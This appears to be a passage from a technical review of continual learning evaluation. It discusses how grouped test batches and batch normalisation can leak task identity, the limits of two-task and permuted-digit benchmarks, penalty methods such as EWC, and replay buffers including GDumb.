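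iTAML's final accuracy there was 77.79%, which they report as 21.3 points above the best earlier method. On Split MNIST they set iTAML's 97.95% beside 19.80% for EWC and 92.20% for gradient episodic memory. These figures are identical to those in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, where a simple network classified each image separately. The comparison thus mixes the benefit of iTAML's training with that of the grouped test. Kim and colleagues call the requirement of single-task batches impractical, because test items usually come one at a time.

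In *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how much a method can gain from seeing test images of the same task together. They studied DAP, which starts from a large pre-trained image model and keeps its weights fixed. For each image, DAP generates a prompt, a set of learned vectors that go into the model along with the image and steer it towards the current task. Some of the generator's settings depend on a vote among the images in the batch about which task they belong to, and in DAP's test each batch contained only one task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with one image per batch, which removes the vote.

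| Dataset | DAP, single-task batches | DAP, one image at a time | L2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.62 | 58.16 | 79.93 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 94.63 | 52.05 | 56.25 |
| ImageNet-R (objects in varied styles) | 74.76 | 37.99 | 59.22 |
| VTAB (a mixed collection) | 84.64 | 79.87 | 77.10 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent over all classes after the last task. L2P is an older method that chooses prompts from a fixed pool. DAP had beaten L2P on all seven datasets in the study, but without the vote it fell behind on all but VTAB. Since only the composition of the test batches changed, this is good evidence that the batches had been revealing the task. Older prompt methods may have a similar problem. *PromptFusion* (2023) points out that L2P and a successor, DualPrompt, assume that a whole batch shares one set of prompts, which causes trouble when a batch mixes tasks.

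Batch normalisation is a less visible route. Many image networks contain layers that subtract the mean of each internal feature and divide by its spread. In training, these layers use the mean and spread of the current batch and keep running averages of both for use at test time. Suppose a feature averages 2 on task 1 and 6 on task 2. After task 2 the running mean is close to 6, so a task 1 image with a value of 2.5 becomes about −3.5 (ignoring the division), whereas the network received +0.5 when it learned task 1. *Continual Normalization* (2022) calls this the cross-task normalisation effect and finds that it increases forgetting.

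If the tester uses the mean of the test batch instead, a batch drawn only from task 1 has a mean of about 2, and the image is back at +0.5. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 4 and the image is at −1.5. The network therefore performs better on single-task batches, even though it receives no task labels.

Published practice varies. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) describes "warming up" the layers before testing an old task by passing unlabelled test images from that task through the network. It also reports that HAT, a method that uses task labels, needed separate normalisation for each task because a single shared layer caused high forgetting. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) stores separate statistics for each task and uses them at test time, so something has to select the right set for each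 image.

The effect can be large. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) notes that test-time adaptation methods, which adjust a model to the data it receives after training, get most of their gain from recomputing these statistics on the test data. It reports every result under two protocols. In the main protocol, no prediction may depend on the rest of the batch, so mixed and single-task batches give the same score. The other normalises each image with its test batch, but draws the batch from a shuffled mixture of all the test sets.

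A model can contain signs of the task without leaking task identity. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, trained models with task labels and then tested them across all heads. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification of the task, joint training averaged 0.37 and a replay method 0.22. However, the scores closely followed task difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.88, and the study concludes that reading them as leaked task identity would be wrong.

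A benchmark's name does not reliably show whether the model receives task labels at test time. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) uses a benchmark called multi-domain task-incremental learning, in which a learned router picks the task for each input. By van de Ven and Tolias's definition, a task-incremental test would give the model the task label. A reader has to check what the model receives for each test item and whether anything else in the batch can affect the answer.

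Grouping test items is sometimes realistic. A rover takes thousands of pictures in a row on the same ground, and a system could use this fact in the field as well as in a test. Zhou and colleagues hold that models should be tested on each item independently, which suits a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users. For the rover, a grouped test can be fair if the groups resemble those in the field, including changes of terrain, and if every method compared is allowed to use them.

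### Label-free results with pretrained models

Scores without task labels have risen well above 20% since 2019, mostly because researchers now start from models that have already learned general visual features. *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) follows the usual current protocol, testing the model after each task on all classes seen so far without task labels. It reports the accuracy after the last task and the average over all stages.

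Average accuracy over the stages is usually higher than final accuracy, because it includes early tests with few classes to choose from. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the method EASE averaged 78.31% over the stages on ImageNet-R but finished at 70.58%.

*Miles* (2026) adds a small component to a pretrained model for each new task. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, averaged over stages, was 84.90% with ten tasks and 81.90% with 50. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, it was 93.23% and 90.75%. Splitting the same classes into five times as many tasks therefore lowered average accuracy by three points or less.

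Much of this improvement comes from the pretrained model, as a simple baseline shows. SimpleCIL, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared, doesn't train the pretrained model. It averages the model's features over the training images of each class and assigns a test image to the class with the most similar average. Adding a class adds a new average without changing the old ones. The method needs no task label because it compares a test image with all classes on the same scale. SimpleCIL's final accuracy on the bird species was 86.73%, against 56.25% for L2P and 66.54% for DualPrompt.

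A frozen model can produce good results without task labels, so such results no longer prove that a method can learn new features without forgetting. The results depend on how well the pretrained features already fit the test. Zhou and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because the models had been trained on it. On ImageNet-A, which differs more from that training data, SimpleCIL finished at only 48.91% accuracy.

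### When the deployed system knows the task

Some systems do receive the task label. Van de Ven and colleagues list three ways this can happen: someone supplies the task explicitly, the context makes it clear, or the inputs are easy to tell apart. In their example, someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument to play. Farquhar and Gal's own hospital case may also qualify, because a diagnostic system installed in a particular building can record which hospital it is in. Testing such a system without labels withholds information it would have in use.

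Farquhar and Gal's argument that separate classifiers would usually do better is strong if the aim is only to prevent forgetting. Separate networks forget nothing, because training one doesn't change the others. They would also be hard to beat on Split MNIST, where each task has about 12,000 training images and only two classes. EWC with task labels is within about one point of joint training there, so a cleverer method could gain little.

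The argument is weaker for long sequences of related tasks. Five separate copies of van de Ven and Tolias's network would need about 2.4 million weights instead of 0.48 million, and the total grows with every task. Separate networks also can't reuse what was learned on earlier tasks. The network for the hundredth task starts from scratch, even if the system has already learned almost everything needed for it from the previous 99. This hurts most when the new task has few examples.

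When task labels are available, Van de Ven and colleagues therefore set a different goal: transferring knowledge between tasks to achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and resources than separate networks. Li and colleagues agree that labels shift the problem from preventing forgetting to transferring knowledge efficiently, but note that real systems often cannot guarantee labels.

Task labels are useful for studying transfer because the method doesn't have to identify the task. A poor score without labels could mean that the method learned bad features for the new task, or that it learned good features but could not compare them with those of other tasks. Research with task labels also has some value for systems without them, because accuracy within the task is one of the two factors in Kim and colleagues' decomposition of the final result.

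Known task labels thus remove the need to prevent forgetting, but learning one task can still help with another. To measure that help, a labelled test needs a baseline of separate networks trained on the same data, with their memory use stated. Neither van de Ven and Tolias nor *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* lists this baseline in its Split MNIST results, so their labelled scores of 98% and 99% do not show whether sharing a network helped.

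## More than two tasks, and tasks that resemble one another

Even when the task label is withheld, a test is not demanding if it has only two tasks or if the later tasks look nothing like the earlier ones. Farquhar and Gal require more than two tasks (their fifth condition) and later tasks that resemble earlier ones (their first). They dispute one finding of no forgetting that comes from a sequence breaking both conditions, with only two tasks, both made of scrambled digits.

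### Penalties derived for two tasks

In EWC, the stiffness F_i approximates the curvature of the old task's loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the two are equal near a minimum, so the penalty is a parabola that fits the loss around the old solution. Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) describes the penalty as a proxy that is correct only locally.

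An invented example with a single weight shows what happens further from the weight's old value. Suppose the old task's loss rises by d²/2 + d⁴ when the weight moves a distance d from that value. The second derivative at d = 0 is 1, so EWC's penalty is d²/2.

| Distance from the old value | Actual rise in the old task's loss | EWC's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
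| 2 | 18 | 2 |

One new task may move the weight by 0.1, where the penalty is almost exactly right. If nine new tasks pull it to a distance of 2, the old loss has risen nine times as much as the penalty. Farquhar and Gal use this argument against two-task tests, since after many tasks the model may reach a very different region where the old importance estimates no longer hold. The penalty can also be too large. If the true loss levels off, it holds back a weight that could have moved freely, and the network learns the new task less well.

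Huszár found a separate error that appears only from the third task onwards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give each old task its own penalty, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Suppose task A's loss is θ²/2, so training on A ends at θ = 0, where the loss has a curvature of 1. Task B's loss is (θ − 2)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 2. Training on B with the penalty for A ends at θ = 1. For task C, the method then adds penalties of θ²/2 for A and (θ − 1)²/2 for B, and their sum is lowest at θ = 0.5. The sum of the real losses of A and B is lowest at θ = 1. The penalty for B is centred on a value that A's penalty has already shifted, so adding A's penalty again counts A twice.

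Huszár's correction keeps one spring per weight, centred on the latest weights, and adds up the stiffness from all old tasks:

½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i) (θ_i − θ_B,i)²

With only two tasks, the original and corrected versions are identical. Huszár adds that giving later tasks a larger λ can offset the bias, so a researcher who tunes λ automatically may never notice the bias.

Synaptic intelligence, the method of Zenke and colleagues, measures importance throughout training instead of at the end. Whenever a weight moves, the method multiplies the gradient by the movement, which gives that weight's share of the fall in the loss. The sum of these shares over one task is ω_k, and the stiffness of weight k is

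Ω_k = Σ ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ)

The sum runs over the old tasks, Δ_k is the distance the weight moved during each of them, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the weight barely moved. If moving a weight from 0 to 1 lowered the loss by 0.5, its stiffness is about 0.5, and moving it back to 0 adds a penalty of 0.5.

Zenke and colleagues state that this reasoning holds only for two tasks. A likely reason is that the parabola assumes training on a task ended at the bottom of that task's loss. This is roughly true of the first task, but during the second the penalty keeps the weights from reaching the bottom. Zenke and colleagues still tested ten permuted tasks, and accuracy on the first stayed high while the network learned the other nine. A derivation that covers only two tasks therefore doesn't rule out success on ten, though it doesn't guarantee it. Repairing the derivation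 may not help, since Huszár's version of EWC still forgot every pair of digits but the last when Farquhar and Gal tested it on single-head Split MNIST.

### Two tasks can expose forgetting but not rule it out

*A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (Pfülb and Gepperth, 2019) compared plain networks with several methods meant to reduce forgetting on nine image datasets, always with two tasks. The second task scrambled the pixels of the same ten classes, added one new class to nine old ones, or added five new classes to five old ones.

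The table gives their accuracies on MNIST, measured over both tasks together. "Best" is the highest value during training on the second task, and "end" is the value when that training stopped. For the new digits, each figure is the lowest over several ways of dividing them.

| Second task | Plain network: best | Plain network: end | EWC: best | EWC: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten digits, scrambled | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
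| One new digit | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Five new digits | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With scrambled pixels, even the plain network retains both tasks. With five new digits, its final score is 0.48, about what it would get by classifying only the newer half of the digits correctly. With one new digit, its final score is 0.10, which is consistent with labeling every input as the new digit.

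Pfülb and Gepperth report no forgetting on permuted-pixel tasks for any method or dataset. They had not tried longer task sequences, and they advised caution with permuted tests. Farquhar and Gal correctly object that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already shown forgetting with more permutations, but the studies differ in more than the number of tasks. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiment, a plain network began to forget the first permutation as soon as training on the second started. Pfülb and Gepperth tried several low learning rates for the second task and kept the best result, and smaller steps change the weights learned on the first task less.

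Dropout is a clearer example of a technique that works on two tasks and fails on more. It switches off random units during training, and Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended it for reducing forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that earlier work with these standard techniques had reached reasonable results on at most two permutations. When they extended the sequence, dropout alone did not scale, even after tuning, while the error rate with EWC grew only modestly.

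In Farquhar and Gal's single-head Split MNIST experiment, VCL with a coreset performs about as well as generative replay after two tasks (four digits), and the difference becomes clear only on later tasks. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that storing 40 images per task works as well as training an image generator.

Two-task tests can still reject a method. Pfülb and Gepperth used two tasks because networks already forget badly with only two, and they wanted to know whether forgetting occurs rather than how much. EWC's score of 0.31 on five new digits is a failure, so a longer sequence would add little. But EWC's score of 0.98 on scrambled pixels doesn't show that it will perform well on ten tasks of a different kind.

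### Sequences of a hundred tasks and more

*Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning*, an applied study that uses EWC, found that old tasks became harder to retain as their number grew. It attributes this to saturation of the weights, since EWC marks more of them as important with each task and leaves fewer free to change.

*NEVIS'22* (2022) provides a stream of 100 image classification tasks from 30 years of computer vision research. Its designers randomly sampled papers from each year of several conferences' proceedings and extracted the classification tasks on which those papers had tested their methods, keeping only those with publicly available data. The order and difficulty of the tasks therefore follow the history of the field, and the designers make no further assumption about how tasks are distributed. They want a learner that keeps adapting and becomes more efficient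 over time, even as the tasks grow more complex. Permuted MNIST can't test for this because its permutations are all equally hard.

Over very long sequences, a network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which is a separate problem from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish a new pair of classes using 1,200 training images. They tested the network only on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting could not lower the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

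The decline also occurred in networks with dropout or batch normalisation, and a penalty on large weights reduced it. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random values during training, and networks trained this way continued to learn.

A test with five tasks meets Farquhar and Gal's condition, but it is far too short to show such a decline. Over a short sequence, earlier learning can help. Zenke and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate head for each task. With their penalty, the network did at least as well on each of the later tasks as a network trained from scratch on that task alone. Making the same comparison over a long sequence would show when earlier learning stops helping and starts to hurt.

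### More tasks or more training

Adding tasks usually adds training. Each new permutation of MNIST brings another 60,000 images, so a network that has learned ten permutations has taken five times as many training steps as one that has learned two. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that a network forgets more of the first task with more training time as well as with more tasks. The ImageNet pairs have the same problem, since by the end the network has also received the updates from 2,000 tasks.

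A low score after a long run could come from the number of training steps, the number of task changes, or both. An experimenter can separate these effects by training some networks on two tasks for as many steps as others spend on ten. Dividing a fixed number of steps among more tasks also works, but the network then learns each task less thoroughly.

Splitting one dataset into more tasks avoids the extra training, as long as the number of passes over each task's data stays the same. Li and colleagues ran several methods on 100 classes, divided into either five tasks of 20 or ten tasks of 10. The methods in the table include iCaRL and WA, which replay stored images, and RanPAC, which passes the features of a frozen pretrained model through a fixed random layer before classifying them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, either final or averaged over all stages.

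| Method | Measure | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | final | 20.55 | 10.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | average | 56.38 | 44.88 |
| iCaRL | average | 66.83 | 63.67 |
| WA | final | 58.58 | 51.62 |
| RanPAC | final | 92.43 | 91.83 |

EWC forgot almost everything in both runs, and its score halved from five tasks to ten because the last task covered fewer classes. A network that knew only the latest task, and knew it perfectly, would score 20% with five tasks and 10% with ten. Accuracies from sequences of different lengths are therefore hard to compare unless the report also gives the score for complete forgetting.

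For the other methods, the fall does reflect greater difficulty. With finer splitting, the network trains on fewer classes together and has to distinguish more classes across tasks. Learning without Forgetting loses 11.5 points. RanPAC loses less than one because it doesn't retrain its features. Miles, which also builds on a pretrained model, lost little between 10 and 50 tasks. OCM, a replay method for training in a single pass over the data, scored 43.91% with 10 tasks and 42.77% with 50.

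### Why scrambled digits are an easy case

Farquhar and Gal's resemblance condition excludes Permuted MNIST. They explain why using the output-layer gradient, p_k − y_k, which is a digit's predicted probability minus its correct value. Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 to 4 and is then trained on a 7 that looks like a 1. If it gives the digit 1 a probability of nearly 100%, the gradient for that output is close to 1, and the update sharply lowers the score for that digit. If it had spread its prediction evenly over ten digits, the gradient for that output would be only 0.1.

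The penalty depends only on how far the weights have moved, not on how wrong the predictions are, and at the start of a new task the weights have not moved. Large early updates can therefore move them far before the penalty builds up. With scrambled digits, the early updates are smaller, and the penalty matters throughout training.

To check this, Farquhar and Gal measured the entropy of the network's predictions early in training on a second task. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one digit and, using natural logarithms, 2.30 when it is spread evenly over ten. The average was 0.003 when the network had learned digits 0 to 4 and moved on to 5 to 9, and 0.453 when it had learned normal MNIST and moved on to a scrambled version.

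The first figure corresponds to a network that gives about 99.97% probability to one digit. The second is some 150 times higher, about the entropy of a network that gives 92% to one digit and divides the rest equally. On scrambled digits, the network is thus less confident, but its predictions are on average still far from an even spread.

Farquhar and Gal then measured the gradients directly. They trained a network with VCL on task A for 120 passes, then on task B for 15 batches of 16 images. They recorded the average size of the final layer's gradients over 100 runs for each kind of sequence, with a new permutation each time. In the early batches, the part of the gradient that came from the new data was much larger for the split digits than for the scrambled ones. It was also much larger relative to the penalty's part, so the penalty had less influence and the network forgot more.

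Besides lower confidence, cancellation within each batch may help explain the smaller gradients. In the split sequence, every new image pushes the outputs for the old digits down, so the pushes within a batch add up. Scrambled images come from all ten classes, so some push a given output up and others push it down, and they partly cancel. Either way, the scrambled sequence favours the penalty. The measurements cover only the final layer. Farquhar and Gal say that earlier layers are harder to analyse, but that gradients there are orders of magnitude smaller early in training.

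Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on single-head Split MNIST, and also tried strengthening it only during the first few passes. Nothing improved the results significantly, which suggests that the penalty pulls the weights in the wrong direction as well as being too weak. This is plausible, because it only draws them back towards values that suited the old digits alone.

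Permuted MNIST can even reverse the ranking of methods. VCL does well on it without any stored data, while training on stored data without VCL's updated penalty does worse, even with 200 digits per permutation. On single-head Split MNIST, the penalty fails and only the stored data helps, so a researcher who tested only on Permuted MNIST would pick the method that fails there.

Scrambled tasks also interfere so little because they rely on different weights in the early layers. Zenke and colleagues found that the importance of first-layer weights on one permutation was uncorrelated with their importance on another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared scrambling an 8 × 8 square in the middle of the image with scrambling almost all of it. After the larger scrambling, the two tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, because the ten answers stay the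 same. A penalty on changing important weights works best when the next task mostly uses other weights.

Researchers still use the test. In 2025, Loke and colleagues tested EWC on permuted and rotated digits and concluded that it could be a viable solution for lifelong learning, but results on those two sequences can't support so broad a claim.

The resemblance condition does not specify how often a model must confidently predict an old class. An experimenter could measure how well a benchmark meets the condition by recording, before training on each new task, how many of the new images the model confidently assigns to an old class and how many of those predictions are wrong. Counting the wrong predictions matters because resemblance does not always mislead a model, as in CLEAR.

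### Mixing unrelated classes within a task

The category-randomised setting of Li and colleagues shuffles the classes of several datasets, so classes from different datasets can arrive together. They argue that real data do not come sorted by subject. A home robot may have to learn a new plant and a new pair of shoes on the same day, and a warehouse may receive smartphones and snacks in one shipment.

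Their experiment uses five datasets of ten classes each: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers, and letters in many typefaces. They compare the shuffled sequence with one in which every task comes from a single dataset. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for eight of the methods.

| Method | How it works | One dataset per task | Shuffled classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | frozen pretrained model, random projection | 87.10 | 58.02 | −29.08 |
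| InfLoRA | small trainable additions to a pretrained model | 83.67 | 57.13 | −26.54 |
| DualPrompt | learned prompts for a pretrained model | 73.53 | 52.81 | −20.72 |
| WA | replay of stored images | 83.56 | 71.51 | −12.05 |
| ERACE | replay of stored images | 85.85 | 82.69 | −3.16 |
| iCaRL | replay of stored images | 81.18 | 81.79 | +0.61 |
| Learning without Forgetting | old network's answers as targets | 39.79 | 54.86 | +15.07 |
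| MoE-Adapter4CL | several expert modules and a router | 52.94 | 76.78 | +23.84 |

Among the twenty methods compared, RanPAC drops from second place to eleventh and ERACE rises from third to first. Li and colleagues conclude that many methods for pretrained models exploit similarities among the classes in a task. A prompt for a task of handwritten digits can capture features that all digits share, but a prompt for a digit, an aeroplane and a shirt has to compromise between their different features. MoE-Adapter4CL can send each group of classes to a different expert, which would explain its gain.

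The shuffle also makes tasks resemble one another. With one dataset per task, an image's style almost identifies its task. A photograph of a house number can only belong to the house-number task, which narrows the choice to ten classes that the network learned together. After the shuffle, a handwritten 3 may belong to one task and a handwritten 8 to another, so the network has to separate similar classes that it never saw together. Farquhar and Gal ask for this resemblance between tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of RanPAC's loss comes from it and how much from the mixture within each task. A sequence that shuffled the classes within each dataset, but never across datasets, would help to separate the two effects.

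The outcome also depends more on chance. Over repeated runs, the standard deviation of InfLoRA's final accuracy rises from 0.93 to 9.25 points, and that of BiC, another replay method, from 0.75 to 10.34. EWC's apparent gain of 2.46 points is smaller than its standard deviation in either version. A single shuffle can therefore misrank methods less than about ten points apart, so a fair comparison needs to test every method on the same several shuffles.

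## No unrestricted replay of old data

The most accurate method on Li and colleagues' shuffled sequence replays stored images. Farquhar and Gal's fourth condition bars "unconstrained retraining on old tasks", so anyone who applies it has to decide how much replay counts as unconstrained.

### From no stored data to joint training

At one extreme, a learner keeps no old data, only its weights and perhaps, as in EWC, a record of how important each one is. A learner with a small buffer of old examples combines a batch of them with a batch of new examples at each training step. Generative replay stores no original examples but can generate as many imitations of them as the experimenter wants. At the other extreme, the learner stores every example and trains on all of them whenever a new task arrives.

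This last case is joint training. If the buffer holds all the old data and the tasks are equally large, van de Ven and Tolias's replay loss becomes the average loss over all the data so far, which doesn't depend on task order. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) and Pelosin and Torsello's *Smaller Is Better* (2021) make the same point.

Replay from a buffer can come close to unrestricted replay long before the buffer holds all the old data. In one experiment in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), five new examples arrive at a time and the learner replays 80 stored ones with them, so old data make up 94% of each update. With this much replay, plain replay became more accurate than the paper's own method, but the paper describes the setup as close to ordinary training on a growing pool of data.

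A buffer can also work when it is tiny compared with the stream. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained a reinforcement learning agent on 900 million frames from a sequence of tasks. The agent forgot only slightly more with a buffer of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million.

### How a buffer is filled

A small buffer needs a rule for choosing which examples to keep. In reservoir sampling, the first M examples fill the buffer's M slots. For each later example, the nth in the stream, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new example replaces the one in the slot with that number. Otherwise, the program discards the new example.

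The nth example therefore enters with probability M/n. Each earlier example was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1), and an example in the buffer survives this step with probability (n − 1)/n. The product is again M/n, so the buffer is always a uniform random sample of the stream so far. This method doesn't require the length of the stream or the points where tasks begin.

A uniform sample can miss whole classes when the buffer is tiny. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, each class has about a 37% chance of having no example left at the end. A ring buffer prevents this by giving each class a fixed number of slots and overwriting that class's oldest example with its newest. However, it requires fixing the number of classes in advance and leaves many slots empty early in training.

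*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) uses a class-balanced sampler that avoids both drawbacks. The sampler stores new examples of a class until the class has an equal share of the buffer. When the buffer is full, each addition replaces a random example from the largest class. On Split MNIST with 500 slots, each digit seen so far has 250 images after the first task, 125 after the second and 50 at the end.

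Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, compared these kinds of rule on 85 classes of CIFAR-100. The ring buffer was more accurate with an average of one slot per class (56.2% against 53.1% for the reservoir), but the reservoir was more accurate with 13 slots per class (68.5% against 64.3%). The same reversal occurred on their three other datasets. They therefore suggest starting with a reservoir and switching to a balanced buffer once some class has only one example left.

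In *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) found that networks are less likely to forget examples they learned quickly, and that forgetting depends strongly on whether the replay buffer holds quickly or slowly learned examples.

### Five cycles through all the tasks

Farquhar and Gal tested the effect of allowing retraining. They ran single-head Split MNIST as before, but cycled through the five tasks five times, roughly as earlier researchers who allowed retraining had done. They cut the training on each task from 120 passes to 10 per cycle and kept the stored samples. The regularisation-based methods still did badly, and the test still distinguished them from methods that replay stored or generated data.

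Lifting the condition therefore did not give misleading results in this experiment, whereas giving the network separate heads or task labels made all the methods look alike. Lifting it probably did no harm because the tasks still came in blocks. Every cycle ended with ten passes over 8s and 9s, during which the network did not train on the other digits. If Farquhar and Gal had mixed all five tasks in every batch, the run would have been joint training, with no forgetting to prevent. They tried only one form of retraining on one easy dataset.

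The case for the condition thus rests on how people would use these systems. Cycling requires someone to keep the data indefinitely, and anyone allowed to do that can also shuffle the data and train on all of it jointly, unless that takes too much computation. Different applications also need different limits. A hospital that has to delete patient records cannot keep any for replay. A rover can store photographs of old terrain but has to drive back to practise on it. Licences can also forbid storing raw data, as Weißflog, Protzel and Neubert (2024) point out in *FETCH*.

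### Training on the buffer alone

Many benchmarks allow a buffer of old examples, and Prabhu and colleagues asked how well a learner could do with nothing else. Their method, GDumb (short for greedy sampler and dumb learner), only fills a balanced buffer while the data arrive. When predictions are needed, it trains a network from scratch on the stored examples. If the test provides task labels, it ignores the outputs that belong to other tasks. Because it trains a new network each time, GDumb has no earlier training to forget, but it also learns nothing from the examples it discards.

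Prabhu and colleagues compared GDumb with published methods in ten settings taken from other papers, mostly using the scores those papers reported. They trained GDumb the same way in every setting, without tuning it for any of them. The table shows a selection of the results as final accuracies in per cent. "One pass" means that a method may use each new example only once.

| Setting | Images in buffer | GDumb | Best rival with a buffer |
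|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, one pass, no task labels | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 (ER-MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, no task labels | 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 (ER-MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, no task labels | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (ER-MIR variant) |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 (GSS) |
| Tiny ImageNet, many passes, task labels | 9,000 | 57.3 | 49.9 (iCaRL) |
| Tiny ImageNet, many passes, task labels | 4,500 | 45.5 | 48.6 (iCaRL) |
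| CIFAR-100, one pass, task labels | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (replay by Chaudhry and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, many passes, no task labels | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 (BiC) |

ER-MIR replays the stored examples that the next update would harm most, and GSS selects examples with diverse gradients for its buffer. GDumb beat both without either selection method. GDumb used a different network on Tiny ImageNet, so the two rows for that dataset are less comparable.

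GDumb did much worse than the other methods in the last row, where they could train repeatedly on all 500 images of each new class. But in another CIFAR-100 test, where the network first learned 50 classes and then one more at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4% over the stages, against 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL. Adding classes in smaller groups creates more stages at which other methods can forget, whereas GDumb's final network depends only on the final buffer.

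As these results show, the one-pass rule limits how often a method may use a new example, but not how often it may use a stored one. In a supplement, Prabhu and colleagues varied how many passes GDumb made over a buffer of 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a different network from the one in the table. GDumb scored 28.4% after 8 passes, 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. The last run processed 256,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 50,000 in the whole training set. With the same buffer size, ordinary replay scored 33.1% and ER-MIR 40.0%, so a cap on training could have put GDumb behind both.

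However, extra training doesn't explain all of GDumb's lead. After 64 passes over its buffer, GDumb had processed only 32,000 images, less than one pass over the stream, and had already matched ER-MIR. The competing methods evidently used both the stream and their buffers poorly.

GDumb also trained quickly, taking 60 seconds on an older graphics card, while EWC took 250 seconds and gradient episodic memory took 5,238 seconds on a faster one. But the 60 seconds cover training only one network, and a system that has to make predictions after every task would have to train a new one each time.

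GDumb is most useful as a baseline. If a method with a buffer of 500 images scores no higher than GDumb with the same buffer, its score is no evidence that it learned anything from the other 49,500 training images.

### One stored example per class

The replay method that beat GDumb on CIFAR-100 is very simple: at each step, it trains on ten new examples and ten random ones from the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues gave the network task labels and allowed one pass over the data. Naive fine-tuning reached 40.6% accuracy and EWC 41.2%. Replay reached 56.2% with only 85 stored images, one per class, and 68.5% with 13 per class, about the same as joint training (68.3%).

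Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had dismissed this approach because they thought the network would obviously overfit the few stored examples. To see why it works, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on two tasks of rotated digits and kept ten images from the first, one per digit. The network did memorise these images during the second task, reaching a loss close to zero on them. Training on them alone reduced its accuracy on the first task's test images from 85% to 40%. But when it trained on them together with the second task's images, it always did better on the first task than when it trained on the second task's images alone.

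Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the new data act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting only the ten stored images. This fails when the tasks contradict each other, as when a 2 in one rotation looks like a 5 in the other. Accuracy on the first task was then 30% when training on the new and stored images together and 40% when training on the stored images alone.

Replaying even 85 stored images raised accuracy by about 15 points, so a test that allows a tiny buffer is far easier than one that allows none. *Neural Succession* (2026) also found large gains from small buffers when it retrained a network on each of 20 task changes, with buffers of 0 to 1,000 examples. More replay reduced forgetting in every case, and half of the task changes needed 100 stored examples or fewer to meet the study's 10% criterion.

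### When replay does harm

In *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) prove that replay can increase forgetting in linear regression with more weights than training examples. This happens for some specially chosen tasks, and in some settings it happens on average even when the stored examples are picked at random.

An invented example with three weights shows how this can happen. The correct output for every input is 0. After task 1, the weights are (0, 0, 1), and the error on task 1 is zero because that task uses only the first two weights. Task 2 has a single example with input (3, 1, 1), for which the model outputs 1. Suppose training makes the smallest weight change that fits the data.

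| Training data for task 2 | Weights afterwards | Squared error on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New example only | (−0.27, −0.09, 0.91) | 0.08 |
| New example and stored input (1, 0, 0) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| New example and stored inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The error is summed over the two inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Without replay, the first weight takes most of the correction that falls on task 1's weights, because its input is the largest. Storing the first example fixes that weight at 0, so the second weight has to move much further. The error disappears only when the second example is stored too. Forgetting can therefore rise before it falls as the buffer grows.

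*Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) also analyses linear regression, assuming Gaussian inputs and the same number of examples and noise level in every task. It finds that replay can make a model worse at the task it is currently learning. With 3,000 weights, 1,000 examples per task and eight tasks, the error on the newest task falls until the buffer holds about 1,000 examples and then rises.

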